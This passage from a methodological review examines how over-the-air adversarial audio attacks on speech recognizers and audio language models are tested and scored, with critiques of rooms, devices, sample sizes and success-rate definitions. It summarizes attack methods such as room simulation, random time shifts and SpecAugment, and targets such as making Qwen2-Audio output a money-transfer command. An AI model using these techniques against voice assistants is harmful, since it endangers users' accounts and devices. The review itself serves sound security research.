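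This was the only successful attack in the study, but its reported success rate is probably too high because the team calculated it from the same results they used to choose the range. Those results shared the same room, equipment and target phrase. The team also gave no simulated success rate for the fitted clips, so it is unknown how often success in simulation carried over to the room.

It is also uncertain whether a better match to the room caused the improvement. Ettenhofer and colleagues infer that the office's reverberation time was between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. If so, the clips made for 0.2 to 0.3 seconds did not match the office, yet they still did better than the original ones. A narrower range makes the optimizer's task easier, which may have helped in all three cases. In *Imperio* (2019), an attack that achieved substantial success in real rooms, clips made for rooms in general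 succeeded more often than clips adapted to the test room.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out important effects, possibly those of the loudspeaker and microphone, neither of which it included. Equipment alone can make an attack fail. In the echo-free chamber used for *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, error rates were high for the loudest signals because those signals exceeded what the microphone could record.

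But the devices are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the team moved the loudspeaker from 50 centimetres to two metres and then three, using the same equipment, the robust clips' average word error rate rose from 94.80% to 97.64% and then 99.04%. The added distance changed the pattern of reflections and the level of the direct sound relative to the reverberation and background noise, so the room probably also contributed to the failure.

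The team could have helped to separate these causes by measuring the office's impulse response with the same loudspeaker and microphone, then using it to simulate playback of the finished clips. Failure in that simulation would have pointed to linear effects of the room and devices, while clips that worked in it but failed in real playback would have pointed to distortion, noise or something else that an impulse response cannot represent.

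A third possibility is that the clips had little margin. Ettenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer had difficulty finding clips that worked on the recognizer with the room responses applied and stayed within the loudness limit. A clip that only just works in simulation can fail in a real room because of a small error in the simulation. The result therefore does not show that clips prepared in simulation always fail. Metamorph, an attack from 2020 that also used room responses, worked at distances of up to six metres, even without a clear line of sight.

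### One clip, 700 simulated rooms and ten plays

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) set a much stricter condition in simulation. He attacked Wav2Vec2, an openly available speech recognizer, and generated more than 700 room responses by changing the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone. Each virtual room had a wall with the acoustic properties of cloth and a block representing a sofa. The optimizer used all the rooms at every step. It also applied random time shifts and a filter meant to imitate the loudspeaker and microphone.

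A setting called λ controlled how much weight the optimizer gave to hiding the alteration from human listeners. It started at zero and rose by a fixed amount only when the recognizer returned the exact target phrase in every simulated room. A clip that reached a λ of 0.15 had therefore produced the exact phrase in all of the more than 700 simulated rooms at least once.

Protopopov then played the finished clip through a JBL Go 3 portable loudspeaker, recorded it with the built-in microphone of a ThinkPad laptop, and gave the recording to the recognizer. He played one clip ten times for each setting and counted only exact transcriptions as successes. The clip made with all the preparation steps and a λ of 0.15 succeeded in four of its ten plays. To see which steps mattered, he also made clips with one step left out.

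| Step left out | Exact phrase, λ = 0 | Word error rate, λ = 0 | Exact phrase, λ = 0.15 | Word error rate, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 44% | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| Device filter | 0 of 10 | 45% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Room simulation | 0 of 10 | 86% | 0 of 10 | 87% |
| Time shifts | 0 of 10 | 83% | 1 of 10 | 24% |

Without room simulation, the recognizer in this set-up got few of the target words right at either setting. With every step included, the average word error rate was 9% at a λ of 0.15, so the recognizer probably came close to the target phrase in most of the failed plays. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' office, by contrast, the recognizer often returned single words of the target phrase but rarely came close to all of it.

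The apparent benefit of the device filter is less convincing, because the difference between four successes and two could easily be chance, especially with only one clip per setting. The filter passed everything from 50 to 8,000 Hz. Wav2Vec2 takes audio with 16,000 samples per second, which contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the filter removed only frequencies below 50 Hz. The loudspeakers measured for ASVspoof 2019 lost much more of the low range. If the JBL has similar limits, the filter did little to imitate it.

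The clips worked better when the optimizer had to hide the alteration, although Protopopov had expected a quieter alteration to be more fragile. The longer optimization may be the reason, since it exposes the clip to many more random time shifts. The full clip took 11.5 hours to make at a λ of 0.15, against one hour at zero. Protopopov did not test a clip optimized for 11.5 hours with λ kept at zero.

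The paper does not describe the real room, the distance or the target phrase, so readers can't tell how closely the playback conditions resembled the simulated rooms. The perfect simulated score was measured in the same simulated rooms used to make the clip. The drop to 40% may therefore have occurred both because the clip was fitted too closely to those rooms and because the simulation left out some effects of real playback.

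### An audio language model and a laptop loudspeaker

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tried to make the audio language model Qwen2-Audio write "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". Qwen2-Audio was an easier target than SpeechBrain in at least one respect, because the attack audio was pure noise with no original recording underneath, so it did not have to compete with speech. In the SpeechBrain test, the alteration had to override a spoken sentence that had, on average, more than 30 times the alteration's power.

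In file tests, the team tried all three target outputs with noise lasting two or four seconds and at two maximum amplitudes. For each of the 12 combinations, the model processed the same audio with ten decoding seeds, which are starting values for the random choices a language model makes as it generates text. The output exactly matched the target every time, a success rate of 100%.

For the playback test, the researchers played four-second clips through the loudspeaker of an HP Chromebook, recorded them on an iPhone 15 and uploaded the recordings to the model. An attack succeeded if the target words appeared in the model's output.

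The team varied the audio at each optimization step rather than simulating rooms. They used up to three changes: time shifts, random noise and SpecAugment, which removes randomly chosen bands of frequencies. The success rate after playback was 0% with no changes, with time shifts alone, and with time shifts and noise. It was 70% with time shifts and SpecAugment, and 100% with all three.

These percentages again come from ten decoding seeds, so a rate of 70% means that seven of ten generated texts contained the target, not that seven of ten plays worked. The paper does not state the number of plays, the room or the distance, and it gives no separate playback rates for the three target outputs. All the seeds may have used a single recording, in which case the test does not measure how much the result would vary from one play to the next.

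SpecAugment's effect fits the idea that frequency response matters, since a clip that works with some frequency bands missing should also work through a small loudspeaker that reproduces some bands poorly. Sadasivan and colleagues succeeded without simulating rooms, although Protopopov's clips failed without this step. If the iPhone was close to the Chromebook, there may have been little reverberation. The two attacks also differ in many other ways, so the results don't contradict each other.

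The 100% success rate by file and the 0% rate after playback may come from different clips. The file test used the basic method with several durations and amplitudes, and Sadasivan and colleagues do not say whether they played one of those clips. They compare file and playback directly only in a later test of defences, which used the "Hey Qwen" noise prepared for playback. The original file and the iPhone recording both had a 100% success rate when left unchanged.

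The defence tests show that playback weakened the attack, even though the success rate without defences stayed the same. Changing the sample rate by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2 left the original file's success rate at 100% but reduced the recording's to 0%. Milder noise reduction left both at 100%, but at the strongest setting the original succeeded with 70% of seeds and the recording with none. EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped the recording at every compression level. It also stopped the original at every level except the highest quality, where the attack succeeded with 50% of seeds.

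A 100% success rate does not show how close a clip is to failing. Without further processing, this clip worked as often after playback as before, but the played-back recording failed after modest processing that the original survived. A product that resamples, filters or compresses sound differently might have the same effect. The tests do not show which products would, since the team processed the finished recordings on a computer.

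Sadasivan and colleagues also used noise to disrupt the transcription of ordinary speech. They measured the disruption with perplexity, which here shows how uncertain the model was about the text it produced from the audio. A value of 1 means complete certainty. In file tests on 2,000 speech clips, average perplexity was 10.26 with the stronger adversarial noise and 1.35 with random noise of similar strength. In playback tests on 25 speech clips, it was 14.08 with adversarial noise and 2.99 with random noise.

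This comparison can't show that the attack is stronger after playback, though it may look that way. The speech clips were different, the team had prepared the played noise for playback, and the results varied widely, with standard deviations above the averages in both adversarial tests. Random noise also did more damage after playback, which suggests that the recording process itself added difficulty. Errors from recording help an untargeted attack but usually hinder a targeted one.

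### Which pairs are comparable

The tests by Ettenhofer and colleagues and by Protopopov are the most alike. In both, the attacker had full access to a speech recognizer, altered existing audio, needed the recognizer to output an exact phrase, and played each clip ten times. But Ettenhofer and colleagues' 0% comes from 49 clips for one phrase, and Protopopov's 40% comes from a single clip in an undescribed room, so the difference is not good evidence that Protopopov's method is better.

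The 2023 carry-over rates from Li, Wang and colleagues are for speaker verification, where a clip only has to push a similarity score over a threshold. They are therefore not directly comparable with success rates for producing a complete phrase. The Qwen2-Audio rates count seeds instead of plays, so they can't be averaged with any of the others.

| Attack | Before real playback | After real playback | Same clips? | Usable as a carry-over rate? |
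|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, original reverberation range | 86.16% of simulated tests | 0.00% of plays | Yes | Yes: 0% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, range fitted to the office | No simulated rate given | 8.40% of plays | Unknown | No; the team also chose the range by its playback results |
| Li, Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 98% as files | 50% | Not established | No; 49% to 51% if the clips were the same |
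| Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023, no simulator | 100% as files, by selection | 53.3% on average | Yes | Yes, for two phones half a metre apart in a studio |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023, simulator and file jointly | 100% as files, by selection | 73.6% on average | Yes | Yes, for the same set-up |
| Protopopov, all steps, λ = 0.15 | Exact phrase in all 700+ rooms, implied by the procedure | 4 of 10 plays | Probably | Only for one clip, and from rooms used to make it |
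| Sadasivan and colleagues, no preparation for playback | 100% of seeds, as files | 0% of seeds | Not established | No |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, all three steps, "Hey Qwen" | 100% of seeds, as a file | 100% of seeds | Yes | Only for one clip, with an unstated number of plays |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, untargeted noise | Perplexity 10.26, as files | Perplexity 14.08 | No | No |

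## The choice of rooms, loudspeakers, microphones and distances

A carry-over rate depends on the room, equipment and positions used in the test. Ettenhofer and colleagues measured a rate of 0% in one small office, with one loudspeaker and one microphone, and the rate might have been different in another office. Every playback test in effect samples the setups in which an attack could happen, and most of these samples are very small.

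Researchers can use such a sample to make claims of different scope. The narrowest is that a clip worked in one particular setup, which a single success proves. To claim that an attack works in all the tested setups, they need separate results for each setup and, if one clip is supposed to work in all of them, results for that clip in each. People worried about a real attack want to know about untested setups, such as their own kitchens, and any claim about those setups rests on an inference from the tested ones.

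### What a handful of rooms can represent

Suppose a team draws k rooms at random and the attack works in every one. If the attack works in a share p of all rooms, the chance of this result is p^k. The smallest share that would still produce it 5% of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/k)

which is 5% for one room, 37% for three, 74% for ten and 95% for 59. Success in three rooms out of three is therefore compatible with an attack that fails in most rooms.

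Real tests are weaker evidence than this, because researchers use the rooms they have rather than a random sample. A thousand plays at one position can measure the success rate there very precisely without showing how well the attack would work in another room. Moving the loudspeaker around helps somewhat, but all positions in a room share the same walls, furniture and background noise. Equipment raises the same problem, since two phones are a very small sample of the phones in use.

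In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues use distance, acoustic environment and equipment as separate criteria for an attack's strength. They consider an attack weaker if it depends on particular equipment. They also don't assume that an attack works in conditions where nobody has tested it, as their entry for the attack by Qin and colleagues shows.

### Real playback without a room

*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* shows why "played over the air" is too coarse a description of a test. The paper's only playback environment is an anechoic chamber, although according to the abstract the clips are robust when played "in multiple environments". The team used one type of loudspeaker and one measurement microphone, and ran three tests at each sound level. In the two-loudspeaker variant, the microphone was about 15 centimetres from the loudspeakers.

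The single-loudspeaker results are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit for the word error rates. For sound levels between 60 and 70 decibels, the averages are 3.0 and 4.0, depending on the decoder. These may be average numbers of wrong words, in which case the single-loudspeaker clips mostly failed. As percentages, they would mean near-perfect success, but that reading doesn't fit the two-loudspeaker test, which averaged 0.5 over four trials, three of them without errors. The fourth trial would then have an error rate of 2%, or one wrong word in fifty, and a spoken command is far shorter than that.

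In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) used an anechoic chamber to separate the effects of devices from those of rooms. They put a high-quality loudspeaker half a metre from four phones and played clips made with Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method, which work as files. The recordings from all four phones gave transcripts with wrong characters, so the equipment alone was enough to break the attack. *Imperio* therefore goes too far when it dismisses anechoic-chamber tests as effectively the same as giving the recognizer a file.

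The team also measured how strongly each phone picked up different frequencies. The four curves had a similar overall shape below 8,000 Hz, probably because manufacturers optimize phone microphones for speech, but they differed in detail. Between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, the response varied by 6 dB on an iPhone 8 and by 3 dB on a Samsung S7.

Next, they took measurements in an office, a corridor and a home. At half a metre the three places gave similar curves, because the direct sound was much stronger than the reflections. At eight metres, which they could test only in the office and the corridor, the curves varied more with frequency and no longer resembled each other. Carlini and Wagner's clips never worked at that distance in the office. The lower volume did not cause these failures, because DeepSpeech, the recognizer under attack, adjusts for volume before it analyses the sound.

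From this, the team concluded that an attacker can prepare for the devices' effects, which are similar across phones and do not change with distance, but that the room's effects become less predictable as the distance grows. This conclusion fits the measurements, but the team chose a loudspeaker with a fairly flat response so that the phones would account for most of the device effects. A cheap television or a small portable loudspeaker would add effects of its own. The choice is reasonable if the attacker brings the loudspeaker, but less so if the attacker takes over one already in the room, a scenario the paper also includes.

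### Imperio in four rooms

The *Imperio* team tested more rooms than most. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recognizer, with full knowledge of the model, and prepared their clips in simulated box-shaped rooms with sides of 2 to 15 metres. They then played the clips in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. For each condition they made 20 clips, played each one five times, and counted how many produced the whole target phrase. (They left out clips that were too distorted to play, although the tables always give 20 as the total.)

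In the laboratory, the best way to prepare clips depended on the reverberation time. At the shortest, 0.42 seconds, clips made with short simulated room responses (512 samples) succeeded most often (5 of 20), compared with 2 of 20 for clips made with long responses (8,192 samples). At 0.65 seconds, none of the short-response clips worked, but 2 of 20 long-response clips did. The long-response clips also had stronger alterations, which may partly explain their robustness.

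The team used the long responses for the clips they played in the three ordinary rooms. To their surprise, the lecture room gave the best result, although it had the longest reverberation time. The positions of the equipment offer a partial explanation. Direct sound weakens with the square of the distance r, while the energy of the reflections grows with the reverberation time T and shrinks with the room's volume V. The ratio of direct to reflected energy is therefore proportional to

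V ÷ (T × r²)

The table applies this formula to the published floor plans, assuming that all the rooms have similar ceiling heights and that the loudspeaker radiates equally in all directions. The ratios are relative to the office.

| Room | Reverberation time | Distance | Direct to reflected energy | Word error rate | Full phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, shortest setting | 0.42 s | 3.0 m | 4.2 | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
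| Meeting room | 0.74 s | 1.9 m | 4.0 | 55.3% | 1 of 20 |
| Laboratory, middle setting | 0.51 s | 3.0 m | 3.5 | 42.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room | 0.80 s | 2.9 m | 3.2 | 40.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, longest setting | 0.65 s | 3.0 m | 2.7 | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Office | 0.64 s | 3.7 m | 1.0 | 74.0% | 1 of 20 |

The office had the shortest reverberation time of the three ordinary rooms, but it was also the smallest and had the longest distance between loudspeaker and microphone, so reflections made up more of what the microphone recorded. That would explain why it gave the worst result. The meeting room does not fit this pattern, and with only one position per room, there is no way to tell whether the room or the position was responsible. The ranking is also based on word error rates. When complete phrases are counted instead, the best and worst rooms differ by one clip (two against one).

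The tests without a line of sight changed several conditions at once. In the lecture room and the meeting room, the loudspeaker stood on the floor under a table, closer to the microphone than in the line-of-sight tests. No clip worked in either room, and the word error rate rose by 31.3 points in the lecture room and 6.7 in the meeting room. For the office test, the loudspeaker stood outside the room with the door open, and one clip still produced the full phrase.

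*Imperio* concludes that one version of a clip is enough for a wide range of rooms. The results don't establish this, because the tables give the number of successful clips in each room but don't identify them. The two successes in the lecture room may have come from different clips than the single success in the meeting room. No clip worked in all six placements, since two had no successes.

The team argue that an attacker needs only one successful clip and can choose the most robust from a batch. This is fair, but the attacker would have to choose before entering the victim's room. The strategy therefore depends on whether a clip that works in one room is more likely to work in another, which results for individual clips would have shown.

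The laboratory comparison between general and room-adapted clips is also less clear-cut than the conclusion drawn from it. Clips made for rooms in general had lower word error rates than clips adapted to the laboratory (42.2% against 65.0% when the original audio was speech). For complete phrases, the general clips did better with speech (five against two) but worse with music (one against two) and birdsong (none against two), so each approach succeeded with 6 clips out of 60.

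The adaptation was also imperfect, because the simulated rooms meant to resemble the laboratory had ceilings of three to five metres, while the real ceiling was about 2.8 metres high. *Imperio* shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing the room, but it does not rule out that knowing the room would help.

### Metamorph on one office floor

*Metamorph* used full access to DeepSpeech to make 20 clips, nine from music and eleven from speech. It prepared them with 370 measured impulse responses from public databases, which covered 21 environments and distances of up to three metres. None came from the building where the attack was tested. It then played each clip 100 times at each of 29 locations, recorded the sound on phones, and gave the recordings to the recognizer. That is 58,000 plays for a full set of clips, but all took place on one office floor of about 11 by 7 metres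 and in the adjoining corridor.

With a clear line of sight, the most robust version of the attack produced the full phrase every time at up to five metres, 90% of the time at six and 50% at eight. A less noticeable version succeeded more than 90% of the time at up to three metres, but 50% of the time at five and 5% at eight.

These results are better evidence about unseen setups than most, because the attack worked in a building not used for the simulations and at twice the distance they covered. However, the team chose some of the attack's settings by comparing success rates at three metres, and does not say where it measured those rates. If it measured them in the office used for the final tests, that setup was not entirely unseen.

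The headline success rate for the 20 locations without a line of sight is 85.5%. The paper's introduction describes this as the average for "most" such settings, and a poster about the same work describes it as the average over 11 of the 20 locations. The detailed results show that these 11 are the locations where the robust version succeeded at least 85% of the time. The team gives no other criterion, so the results determined which locations were included in the average.

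The paper's floor plan also shows the success rate for each location. The average is about 94% for the 11 locations and about 75% for all 20, so neither matches the 85.5% figure. The 16 best locations average 85.5%, which may be where the figure comes from. At the other four, the success rate was between 18% and 45%.

An average of 75% from behind walls and partitions would still be a strong result, and it is the fairer summary because an attacker who cannot measure success at the victim's device has no way to pick out the good locations. The worst location was in a corner, where the team blames reflections from nearby walls, tables and monitors. The microphone faced a wall on the left throughout, and the attack generally worked better with the loudspeaker on that side, so turning the phone around might have changed the results across locations. The version with the less noticeable alteration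 did not exceed 25% at any of the 20 locations.

The choice of phone also affected the success rate. The team tested the robust version at five metres and the less noticeable one at three, and both worked nearly every time on the iPhone 8 and the Samsung S7. On a Google Nexus 5X, the cheapest of the four phones, they worked about 65% and 50% of the time, respectively. The team suspect inferior hardware, which may be right, but differences in the phones' recording software are another possible cause. The chamber measurements offer little help in predicting which phones will resist the attack. The iPhone's response varied twice as much as the Samsung's between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, yet the attack worked equally well on both.

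### FakeBob and the change of phone

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, found a similar effect for speaker recognizers. Their FakeBob attack alters one person's speech so that the recognizer takes it for someone else's. They played the clips in one room of 10 by 4 by 3.5 metres and submitted the recordings as files. In the basic setup, a JBL Clip 3 portable loudspeaker stood one metre from an iPhone 6 Plus in a fairly quiet room, and the recognizer identified the speaker as the person the attacker had chosen in 100% of cases.

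Replacing the iPhone with an OPPO phone, with everything else unchanged, lowered the success rate to 80%. With a Dell laptop as the loudspeaker, the same change lowered it from 100% to 78%, and with Shinco broadcast equipment, from 89% to 75%. The drops ranged from 14 to 22 percentage points.

Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that the iPhone has better sound quality, but the OPPO phone recorded ordinary voices well enough in their control test with unaltered speech. With that phone, the recognizer wrongly rejected 6% of enrolled speakers' recordings when the laptop played them and none with the other two loudspeakers. Whatever the difference between the phones was, it mattered mainly for the adversarial clips, so a tester who checks only that a setup records normal speech properly could miss it.

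The experiments cover a good range of conditions, but mostly one at a time. For the main recognizer, the team used three loudspeakers, two phones, six distances and ten noise conditions, and tested 20 of the 360 possible combinations. Success was 80% with the OPPO phone, 40% at four metres and 50% in restaurant noise, each with the rest of the basic setup unchanged. These results do not determine the rate for an OPPO phone at four metres in a restaurant. It would be 16% if the losses were independent, but could be close to zero if each difficulty reduces a clip's margin for error.

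### Whether newer tests cover more setups

The tests that followed have not consistently widened the range, as the examples in this table show.

| Test | Places | Loudspeakers | Microphones | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szurley and Kolter, 2019 | Anechoic chamber | One model | 1 | Varied to change the sound level |
| *Imperio*, 2019 | Laboratory and 3 rooms | Not named | Not named | 1 to 6 m |
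| FakeBob, 2019 | 1 room | 3 | 2 phones | 0.25 to 8 m |
| *Metamorph*, 2020 | 1 office floor with corridor | 1 | 4 phones | 0.5 to 8 m in line of sight |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, 2023 | 1 office | 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 3 m |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 studio | 1 phone | 1 phone | 0.5 m |
| Protopopov, 2026 | Not described | 1 | 1 laptop | Not given |

The 2025 dataset described in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* covers a wider range of equipment, with three playback and three recording devices. None of the tests in the table combines several ordinary rooms with several named loudspeakers and microphones, so they cannot show whether a device that resists an attack in one room also resists it in another.

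### Playback level and background noise

Distance also affects how loud a clip is at the microphone. The FakeBob team measured the level at each distance, so readers can roughly separate the two effects in their results.

| Distance | Level at the microphone | Adversarial success | Enrolled speakers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 70 dB | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 m | 68 dB | 100% | 0% |
| 1 m | 65 dB | 100% | 0% |
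| 2 m | 62 dB | 70% | 5% |
| 4 m | 60 dB | 40% | 10% |
| 8 m | 55 dB | 10% | 32% |

In open air, sound from a small source loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, or 18 dB from one metre to eight. In this room it lost only 10 dB, because reflections kept the level up. The microphone at eight metres therefore received a fairly loud signal that was largely reflected sound.

The same team's noise tests indicate that the lower level alone doesn't explain the failures. With the microphone at one metre and the clips at 65 dB, white noise at 45 dB reduced the success rate from 100% to 75%. The rate fell to 70% with noise at 50 dB, 57% at 60 dB and 20% at 65 dB. The paper gives no noise level for the quiet room, but since every clip worked there at one metre, its background noise must have been less disruptive than white noise at 45 dB. The clips that reached the microphone at 55 dB were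 therefore at least 10 dB above the equivalent white noise. At one metre, that margin would have given a success rate somewhere between 57% and 70%, so noise alone can't explain the 10% at eight metres. Reflections probably caused most of the failures.

This reasoning is possible only because the team reported the levels. Without them, a reader could not tell whether an attack that fails at eight metres would work again at a higher volume. The missing figure for the quiet room is also a gap. The drop from 100% to 75% came from noise at 45 dB, which is within the range *Metamorph* gives for normal conversation. Two rooms that both seem "relatively quiet" could therefore give quite different results.

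The type of noise matters as well as its level. At 60 dB, FakeBob's success rate was 50% in bus or restaurant noise and 66% in one of two kinds of music. *Metamorph* mixed noise into its files digitally and found that, as the noise grew louder, human voices harmed the attack more than engine noise or music did. Playing the attack clip louder does not always help, because it can overload the microphone, as happened in Szurley and Kolter's chamber.

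Papers that report a sound level should also say where it was measured. *Metamorph* played its clips at 75 dB against background music that was raised from 35 to 50 dB. The robust version's success rate stayed high throughout, while the less noticeable version's fell to 85% at 45 dB and about 60% at 50 dB. The paper reports a 25 dB margin between clip and noise when the music was loudest, but does not say how far from the loudspeaker the 75 dB was measured. If it was measured at one metre, the direct sound would be about 14 dB weaker at five metres, the distance used for the robust version, leaving a margin of about 11 dB before reflections are added. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by measuring both levels at the microphone.

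## How success is counted and how many plays are needed

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Papers on adversarial audio define both in several ways, so two teams could play the same clips in the same room, get the same transcripts and still publish different success rates. Many published rates also come from so few plays, or so few separate clips, that the true rate could be far from the reported one.

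### What counts as a success

Under the strictest common criterion, a targeted attack on a speech recognizer succeeds only if the recognizer returns the attacker's exact words and nothing else. According to *Imperio*, only this counts as success in a real attack. Word error rate is more lenient because it gives credit for partial results. If the target is "open the door", the transcripts "open a door" and "open the drawer" each have one wrong word in three, so both score 33%. However, a voice assistant might obey the first and would probably open nothing in response to the second.

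A set of clips can have a lower average word error rate and still produce fewer complete phrases. At the shortest reverberation time in the *Imperio* laboratory, the clips made with long room responses had a lower average than those made with short ones (33.3% against 42.2%), but fewer of them produced the whole phrase. They had more near misses, which lower the average but are useless to an attacker who needs every word.

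On a live device, a tester can count executed commands instead. This can be more lenient than the exact phrase, since the device may act on an imperfect transcript, or stricter, since the device must also wake up and accept the command. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) describes an attack in which an Amazon Echo speaker obeys synthetic speech that it plays itself. The team reports 100% success at buying items, from five attempts, although the Echo understood the intended product only four times and put a different one in the cart the fifth time. Phone calls succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts. The numbers had 14 digits, and one misheard digit is enough to make a call fail. (These commands were ordinary speech. The paper calls adversarial commands "not yet very reliable" in this attack.)

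Testers can also count successful wake words and successful commands separately, so readers can see which part failed. *BarrierBypass* (2023) does this for ordinary voice commands played to smart speakers through physical barriers.

When testers play each clip several times, they need a further rule for combining the results. Some count a clip as successful if it works at least once, and others require it to work in most plays. If a clip works with probability p in each play, and the plays are independent, the chance of at least one success in k plays is

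1 − (1 − p)^k

A clip that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten plays. If one working play counts as success, a team that doubles the number of plays will report a higher success rate for the same clips.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in research on getting text chatbots to answer harmful requests. They criticize a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. In their own test, they sent Llama 2 each unaltered request 50 times, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. Another team had reported 31% for the same requests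 using one response each, though its settings and scoring system were different.

Playing each clip only once doesn't show how reliably it works. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) reports 225 over-the-air tests, each with a different combination of nonsense words meant to sound like a wake word and a command, of which four worked. That result alone could mean that four combinations work reliably, or that all 225 work about 2% of the time. In repeated tests, a combination that had worked over the air did not necessarily work again, whereas the results with audio files were reproducible.

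### One set of results, several success rates

Teams also choose which attempts to count when they calculate a success rate. They can divide the number of successes by the number of examples they tried to make, the number that worked as files, or the number they selected from those that worked as files.

Suppose a team tries to make ten examples, and five of them work when fed to the model as files. The team plays each of these five over the air ten times and gets 10, 10, 4, 1 and 0 successes.

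| What the team counts | Of the five played examples | Of all ten attempted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful plays | 25 of 50 = 50% | 25 of 100 = 25% |
| Examples that work at least once | 4 of 5 = 80% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Examples that work in most plays | 2 of 5 = 40% | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| Plays of the best example | 10 of 10 = 100% | Does not apply |

All of these figures are correct, and a paper could call any of them "the success rate". The 50% is a carry-over rate, counted by plays. The 25% is closer to the success rate of the whole attack, but it assumes that the five file failures, which the team never played, would each have failed all ten plays.

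The choice of denominator affects published results too. Qin and colleagues reported a success rate of about 50% for their less noticeable clips, but this excludes the 19% of robust clips that they could not make less noticeable. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 40%. Ettenhofer and colleagues likewise scored only the clips for which the optimizer had found a working version. This makes little difference for "Please open the door", but the optimizer failed in about half of its attempts at the longest phrase, so a success rate based on finished clips would be about twice the rate for all attempts.

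### What a small number of plays can show

Even with the criterion and the denominator settled, the observed rate is only an estimate of the true rate. The exact 95% binomial interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. If it were at the upper end, a result at least as low would have a 2.5% chance.

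If all n plays succeed, the upper end is 100%, and the lower end comes from the formula used earlier for rooms, with 2.5% in place of 5%:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

For ten plays, this gives 69%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 24 of 24 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| 0 of 24 | 0% | 0% to 14% |
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 40% to 97% |
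| 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |

The five purchases in *Alexa versus Alexa* could therefore have come from an attack that fails half the time. Decimal places can make a result from a small sample look precise. For example, a baseline rate of 77.78% in a 2026 comparison may be 7 successes in 9 attempts.

The last two rows show Protopopov's results with and without the filter meant to imitate the devices. Their intervals mostly overlap. He would have needed about 80 independent plays of each clip to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 20%.

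The same calculation gives the number of plays a strong claim requires. To show that a clip works at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 36 successes in a row, or 72 for 95%. To show that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 368 failures in a row. A single exception in any of these runs raises the number of plays needed.

### Repeated plays of one example

These intervals assume that each play is an independent trial. That can be reasonable for the success rate of one clip in a fixed setup, but not for that of an attack method, because plays of the same clip tend to have the same result. A clip may work nearly every time if it has a large margin and never if it has none.

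Statisticians measure this with a within-example correlation, here called ρ. At ρ = 0, a second play of the same clip is as informative as a play of a new clip. At ρ = 1, all plays of a clip have the same result, so every play after the first is wasted. If a team plays each example m times, for N plays in total, the number of independent plays that would carry the same information is about

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

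With five examples, ten plays each and a correlation of 0.8, this is 50 ÷ 8.2, or about six.

The invented results above are close to this case. A standard estimate of their correlation is 0.75, because two examples always worked and two almost never did. If the 50 plays are treated as independent, 25 successes give an interval of 36% to 64%. The real amount of evidence is closer to three successes in six independent plays, which gives an interval of 12% to 88%. The formula for at least one success in k plays fails for the same reason. With a success rate of 50% per play, it predicts that 99.9% of examples will work at least once in ten plays, but only 80% did.

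Playing the same five clips more often would barely help. If plays of the same clip have a correlation of 0.8, five clips can't provide more information than 6.25 independent plays, however often the team plays them. Playing 25 clips twice each would make the same 50 plays equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and playing 50 clips once each would make them equivalent to 50. But the team would need to repeat some plays to tell clips that work reliably from clips that succeeded by chance.

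Examples can also be related to each other. The 7,200 simulated attacks in *BarrierBypass* come from 12 voice samples, three sound levels, ten combinations of barrier and distance, two smart speakers and ten attempts at each setting. They provide a lot of evidence about how barriers and sound levels affect those 12 samples, but much less about other voices. Similarly, the 100 utterances in the playback test for *Beyond Waveform Robustness* come from only three voices.

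### Plays and decoding seeds

A conventional speech recognizer normally returns the same text for the same file, so any variation between plays comes from the playback. With an audio language model, the text can also vary with the decoding seed, even for the same recording.

Ten seeds run on one recording count as only one playback trial, and each playback rate from Sadasivan and colleagues may be based on no more than that. If all ten succeed, the interval of 69% to 100% applies to further seeds on the same recording. For further plays, the evidence is one success in one trial, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 2.5%. To measure variation across both seeds and plays, a tester needs several recordings of each clip and several seeds for each recording, and should report the two numbers separately.

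### How Yakura and Sakuma reached 100%

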